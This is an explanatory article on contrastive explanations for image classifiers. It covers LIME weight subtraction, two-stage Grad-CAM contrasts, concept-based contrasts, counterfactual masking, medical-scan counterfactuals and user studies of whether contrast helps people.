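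The explanation of why an object belongs to one class can differ a lot from the explanation of why it belongs to that class and not another. In an example from *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), mentioning the spout may be enough to explain why an object is a teapot and not a vase, even though it doesn't fully explain why the object is a teapot.

### Subtracting one explanation from another

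Suppose a classifier's scores for "husky" and "wolf" are sums over four regions, and a masked region adds nothing.

| Region | Husky | Wolf | Husky minus wolf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Body | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Legs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Whole picture | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |

The two scores add up to 1.5, so they are not probabilities. Many networks compute raw scores like these, called *logits*, and convert them to probabilities in a final step.

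Because the scores are linear, LIME recovers the weights exactly. Its picture for "husky" marks the head, body and legs, and its picture for "wolf" marks the same regions plus the background. The body has the largest weight for "wolf", but it adds just as much to "husky".

Subtracting LIME's weights for one score from its weights for another gives its weights for the difference between the two scores, so the last column is a LIME explanation of why "husky" scores higher than "wolf". The weights for the body and legs cancel, while the head favours "husky" and the background favours "wolf".

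With the head masked, the classifier scores "husky" at 0.4 and "wolf" at 0.6, so its prediction changes to "wolf". Masking only the body gives scores of 0.5 and 0.4, which leaves the lead of "husky" unchanged at 0.1. Masking only the background increases that lead to 0.3. An explanation of "husky" alone gives the background a weight of zero, even when it shows negative regions, so a user would not learn that the background nearly caused a misclassification.

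A region can affect the classifier's prediction even when the difference is zero. If a third class, such as "sled", had a constant score of 0.55, masking the body would lower the "husky" score to 0.5, and the classifier would predict "sled".

With a real network, the subtraction is exact if both surrogates use the same masked copies and keep every region. *CLIMAX* (Nanavati and Prasad, 2023) gives the formula for LIME's ridge regression, which multiplies the list of scores by a matrix that is the same for every class. Subtracting one class's scores from another's therefore subtracts their weights too. The 2016 version of LIME doesn't keep every region, because it picks ten regions separately for each class. If it kept the body for "wolf" but dropped it for "husky", the subtraction would make the body look like evidence for "wolf".

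Rescaling can produce the same error. Heatmap software often scales each map so its largest value is 1. In the example, this would divide the husky weights by 0.4 and the wolf weights by 0.3. The body would then get 0.75 for "husky" and 1 for "wolf", a difference of −0.25 instead of zero.

A third class can affect the difference between two classes' probabilities. Suppose revealing a region takes probability away from "sled", so that "husky" rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and "wolf" from 0.15 to 0.3. The difference doubles, and LIME would give the region a positive weight for it, although "husky" was twice as likely as "wolf" both before and after. Fitting the surrogate to log(husky ÷ wolf) avoids this, because the ratio hasn't changed. If the network computes its probabilities with softmax, this logarithm equals the difference between the two logits, so a user with black-box access can calculate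 that difference from the probabilities.

If a classifier has only two classes, their probabilities add up to 1, so the weights for one class are the weights for the other with the signs reversed. An explanation of the alternative class therefore contains no new information.

### Classes that share most of their evidence

In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) show that explaining two classes separately can reveal little about what distinguishes them. GoogleNet scored a photograph of a screwdriver at 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe", and the Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two classes are almost identical. Subtracting one heatmap from the other makes the handle stand out for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

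Explanations of similar classes often overlap, according to *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025). *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) notes that pixels in the shared area can still matter more for one class than for the other. Subtracting one explanation from the other shows these differences.

Xie and colleagues' method explains up to five top classes at once. It first sorts them into groups whose members compete for the same object. To form the groups, the researchers ran the network on its training images, listed the top classes for each image, and grouped classes that often appeared on the same list. The groups therefore reflect which classes the network confuses rather than dictionary categories. For example, "screwdriver" and "syringe" are close together because they look alike, and "mouse" and "computer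 keyboard" share a group because they often appear in the same photograph.

The method then subtracts in two stages. For one photograph, ResNet50's top classes were "cello" (0.839), "acoustic guitar" (0.081), "banjo" (0.036), "violin" (0.021) and "electric guitar" (0.008). The first stage contrasts {cello, violin} with the other three and shows that the evidence for the two groups lies on different sides of the picture. The second stage contrasts the classes within each group. Between "cello" and "violin", the bottom of the instrument's body supports "cello" and the middle of the strings supports "violin".

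To test the maps, Xie and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tracked

P(class) × (1 − P(rivals)).

This number should fall quickly if a map highlights what separates a class from the alternative classes. With ResNet50 and Grad-CAM, the average area under the curve was 0.0058 for two-stage maps, 0.0072 for maps that contrasted each class with all the others at once, and 0.0075 for separate maps.

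LIME supplied the weakest starting maps of the four explainers tested. On a second measure, which rewards a large fall and penalises marking too many pixels, LIME scored 0.049 with ResNet50, against 0.090 for RISE and 0.080 for Grad-CAM. LIME's regions may be part of the reason. If the handle and shaft of a screwdriver fall in one region, they get the same weight, so subtraction cannot separate them.

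Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, object to multiplying the probabilities because the product can mislead when the alternative starts with a low score, and they use the difference between the two probabilities instead. The product also becomes less sensitive to the alternative as the predicted class's probability falls. If P(class) has fallen to 0.1, a rise in the alternative's probability from 0.02 to 0.5 changes the product by only 0.048 but the difference by 0.48.

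*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) applies the idea to visual concepts instead of regions. Its method collects a network's internal responses to pictures of one class and breaks them into ten recurring patterns, or *concepts*. It then calculates how much each concept adds to the difference between two logits. The method requires access to the network's internals.

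The method also splits each concept's contribution into its effects on the two classes. For beagles and English foxhounds, which ResNet50 often confuses, several important concepts raised the logits of both classes, so their effects partly cancelled out. One concept was very important for "beagle" in general but did little to separate the two breeds. Another favoured "foxhound" even though the method had extracted it from pictures of beagles. When the alternative was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts favoured "beagle".

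Visser and colleagues checked the rankings on 202 pairs of classes. Removing the top two concepts moved the difference between the logits in the expected direction more than removing random concepts did. The rankings' advantage over an ordinary importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the alternative class. They advise caution about the exact sizes of the contributions because the ten concepts only approximate the network's responses.

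### One surrogate for several classes

LIME explanations of several classes may seem to compete with or contradict each other. *LIMEtree* addresses this by fitting one decision tree to all the chosen classes. Each fork in the tree depends on whether a region is visible, and each end point, or leaf, gives a score for every class.

In the husky example, a small tree could first split on whether the head is visible and then, if the head is hidden, on whether the background is visible. The value at each leaf is the average score over all the maskings that reach it.

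| What is visible | Husky | Wolf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Background, but not the head | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This tree shows that "husky" scores higher when the head is visible, and that "wolf" scores higher when the head is hidden but the background is visible. However, it predicts a score of 0.6 for "husky" in the complete picture, while the true score is 0.8. Matching the scores for both classes exactly would take 16 leaves, one for each combination of regions, and a tree that size is much harder to read.

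An unlikely class may score close to zero on almost every masked copy, so a few unusual copies can determine its LIME weights. If a class never scores above 0.01, no region can have a weight above 0.01 when the kernel is wide. But LIME's usual picture doesn't show the size of the weights, so the regions for this class would stand out as sharply as those for a class with a score of 0.9.

Nanavati and Prasad point out that LIME will explain a class even if its sample contains almost no examples of that class. Their method draws samples from a wider neighbourhood until it has some from every class, then adds more from the rare ones. One version fits a linear formula to the *log-odds*,

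log(p ÷ (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the class. The logarithm magnifies changes in small probabilities, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts about as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91.

They report more consistent explanations than LIME and two of its variants, BayLIME and SLIME, but the wider neighbourhood makes the explanations less local. Log-odds depend only on the probability of the class itself, so this version contrasts a class with all the others together and can't show why a network chose "husky" over "wolf".

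### Hiding regions until the class changes

In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) search for a small set of regions whose masking changes the class. They want a set from which no region can be left out, so it is a necessary set made of regions instead of pixels.

1. Mask each region on its own, and stop if this changes the class.
2. Otherwise, take the masked set that has lowered the predicted class's score the most, and try adding each of the remaining regions to it.
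3. Repeat step 2 until at least one set changes the class. If several do, keep the one that lowers the score the most.

In Vermeire and Martens's example, masking a few regions of a photograph classified as "warplane" changes the classification to "wing". The search can return unnecessary regions when the classifier is non-linear, as almost all image classifiers are. They therefore suggest testing all smaller subsets of the returned regions, which is practical only if there are few regions.

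A targeted version continues masking regions until a class chosen by the user ranks first. In the husky picture, masking the head is enough to get "wolf". When scores are additive, as they are here, masking a region reduces the lead of "husky" over "wolf" by that region's value in the class-difference explanation. A user can therefore mask the fewest regions by starting with the largest positive differences and stopping when the lead is gone. The weights for "husky" alone would be a worse guide. If the body added 0.5 to both scores, it would have the largest weight for "husky", but masking it would leave the lead at 0.1.

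Masking can remove evidence for the current class but can't add evidence for another. If nothing in a photograph of a dog counts as evidence for "fire engine" in the network, hiding parts of the dog will probably never produce that classification. Vermeire and Martens suggest limiting the number of steps or the running time so that the search for a suitable mask stops in such cases.

Kelly and Chockler took the alternative class from the classifier's own output. They masked a complete set of pixels, which is enough for the original class on its own and changes the class when hidden, and recorded how the network classified the rest of the image. The network classified the rest of the ladybug photograph as "leaf beetle". They then counted the steps between the original and new classes in ImageNet's hierarchy. These distances were generally modest, with a maximum of 24, and followed similar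 patterns for three networks on three image collections.

A small distance suggests that the complete set contained the details that separate two similar classes. Larger distances are harder to interpret. MobileNet misclassified one photograph as "ox" with a score of 0.29, then classified what remained after masking as "moped" with a score of 0.13. Kelly and Chockler suspect the original mistake may explain this odd result. The masking could also have contributed, since a large part of the picture was missing.

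Hiding the pixels that support the top class may not move the full image's second-ranked class into first place. If both classes rely on the same pixels, hiding those pixels may remove the evidence for both and leave a third class with the highest score.

### Adding what is missing

Some classifications depend on something being absent. A handwritten 3 is a 3 partly because no strokes close its left side and turn it into an 8. Dhurandhar and colleagues call such missing pixels *pertinent negatives* and find them by searching for the smallest addition to the picture that changes the predicted class. LIME and minimal sufficient sets can't reveal these pixels, because they only hide parts of a picture or leave them visible.

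Pertinent negatives work well for handwritten digits, because adding to a digit means drawing white on black. Vermeire and Martens point out that it is much less obvious what "adding" a pixel means in a colour photograph. They also object that the additions can be too small to interpret. A tiny change that flips the class may reveal a weakness in the network without showing anything a person would recognise as part of an 8.

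Another approach copies regions from a photograph of the alternative class. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) describes an early version that tries replacements one after another until the class changes. It also describes a later version that swaps only regions with similar meanings, such as one bird's head for another's. Both need photographs of the alternative class, which a user may not have. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* adds that taking every replacement from one photograph limits the choice and can produce mismatched parts.

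*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to mistakes by comparing a misclassified picture with correctly classified ones and changing the most informative parts until the network gives the intended class. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* uses an image generator but restricts it to the area that matters most for the original class, so the background stays the same. Researchers have not settled what makes a counterfactual good, as *Looking in the mirror* acknowledges. The aims of staying close to the original, looking realistic and revealing what the classifier responds to can conflict.

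*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* gives up realism in order to study the classifier. It starts with a scan that a network has classified as healthy and asks what small change would make the network answer "diseased". Masking is a poor tool for this question, since hiding parts of a scan is unlikely to create a tumour. The method instead borrows pixel values from a scan that the network has already classified as diseased:

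1. Find the diseased scan most similar to the healthy one.
2. Look up the sufficient or complete set that ReX found for the diseased scan, and list its pixel values.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy scan, either where the abnormality was in the other scan or where a clinician wants to test.
4. Move the pixels in the rectangle towards the listed values, a little at a time, until the class changes.
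5. If it doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.

The researchers tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 skin lesion photographs that the networks had classified as negative, including some that did show disease. They counted a counterfactual as successful if it changed the class and stayed within a chosen distance of the original. With complete sets, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs at fairly small distances. Two methods based on image generators usually changed the pictures much more, and one turned different originals into very similar pictures.

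The test favours a method that makes the smallest change it can and stops as soon as the class flips. When the researchers allowed larger changes to the skin photographs, the generators succeeded more often than the new method. The new method's results also depend on having a varied collection of diseased scans to borrow from.

The altered scans aren't meant to show how a disease would develop. If a grey smudge that no doctor would call a tumour changes the classifier's answer to "tumour", the counterfactual has exposed a fault in the classifier. The paper leaves for future work the question of whether clinicians find such pictures useful.

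### Choosing the alternative

The choice of alternative can change the explanation completely. In the guitar photograph, "electric guitar" and "acoustic guitar" are two names for the same object, but "Labrador" names a different one, so contrasting "electric guitar" with "Labrador" would probably mark the guitar for one class and the dog for the other. The two alternatives have nearly the same score, so a user can't tell from the scores alone which contrast would be more informative.

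Xie and colleagues list the alternatives that earlier methods used for contrast: all the other classes together, any other class, the runner-up, a class picked by the user, or the class predicted by a smaller model. The runner-up is a sensible default if the user wants to know what the classifier nearly predicted. But a doctor who wants to rule out a particular disease should name that disease, even if its score is low, and then check that the score varies enough between the masked copies of the image to support an explanation.

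*CASE* (2025) picks alternatives from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a network mistakes each class for each of the others. This finds classes that are hard to tell apart in general, but the usual confusions may not apply to a particular picture. The paper notes that the approach assumes stable relationships between classes that don't overlap.

Elisha and colleagues distinguish questions that contrast the chosen class with one other class ("Why a husky and not a Shih Tzu?") from questions that contrast it with a group ("Why a husky and not another dog?"). Fur texture might separate a husky from a Shih Tzu but be irrelevant to why the network chose "dog" over "cat". They conclude that a contrast with one class may be easier to explain than a contrast with a group. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, the best method scored 25.1 for the contrast with one class and 5.4 for the contrast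 with a group, but the two scores come from different formulas. The group formula also averages over many classes whose probabilities may barely change, so the gap is weak evidence of how much harder the group question is.

### Whether contrast helps people

Xie and colleagues tested whether people could match two heatmaps to two easily confused classes. The participants were 60 postgraduates on a machine-learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates who had never trained a network. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. The one-stage maps in this study were made by multiplying one map by the inverse of the other instead of subtracting.

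| Explanation | Postgraduates correct | First-years correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate maps | 45% | 40% |
| One-stage contrast | 57% | 51% |
| Two-stage contrast | 83% | 75% |

People who saw the separate maps did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Those who saw two-stage maps were also more confident, averaging 3.6 and 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.6 and 1.4 for separate maps.

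This is good evidence that contrast makes two explanations easier to tell apart, but weaker evidence that people understood the network. In one example, people choose between "ambulance" and "police van", and only one of the two maps highlights a red cross on a vehicle. Anyone who knows what an ambulance looks like can match the maps to the classes, whether or not the network relied on the cross. The researchers also limited the study to selected photographs and pairs of classes, and made the maps with RISE, not LIME.

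Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani used LIME in *User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification*. They analysed the answers of 19 expert bird watchers, with a median of 13 years' experience, who had each looked at 24 photographs of ten species. The species were chosen as five pairs that people often confuse, such as the common goldeneye and Barrow's goldeneye, which differ in the shape of a white patch on the face. They showed each photograph once with an ordinary LIME map and once with a map from which they had subtracted the explanation of the similar species, pixel by pixel.

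The bird watchers rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They agreed more strongly that the map emphasised the areas they thought important for identification when it used contrast (median 5) than when it came from ordinary LIME (median 4.5). They were also more willing to recommend the contrasting map for identifying the bird (median 5, compared with 4). Both differences are statistically significant. The contrast did not noticeably improve identification, with 84.9% of answers correct for ordinary LIME and 86.0% for the contrasting maps. These experts already knew most of the birds and had limited room to improve, so the study can't show whether beginners would benefit more.

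In a study with 26 other bird watchers, Soltani and colleagues averaged LIME maps from 11 networks instead of contrasting two classes. Median ratings rose from 4 to 5.5 and from 3 to 5, and accuracy again hardly changed. These rating gains are larger than those from contrasting classes, although the two studies had different participants. The averaged map also includes features that only some of the networks used, so it is closer to a list of useful field marks than to an explanation of any one network.

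Both studies measured whether the maps agreed with the experts' knowledge of birds, not whether the maps helped the experts predict the network's answers. A map could therefore receive a low rating for correctly showing that a network relied on the wrong part of the bird.
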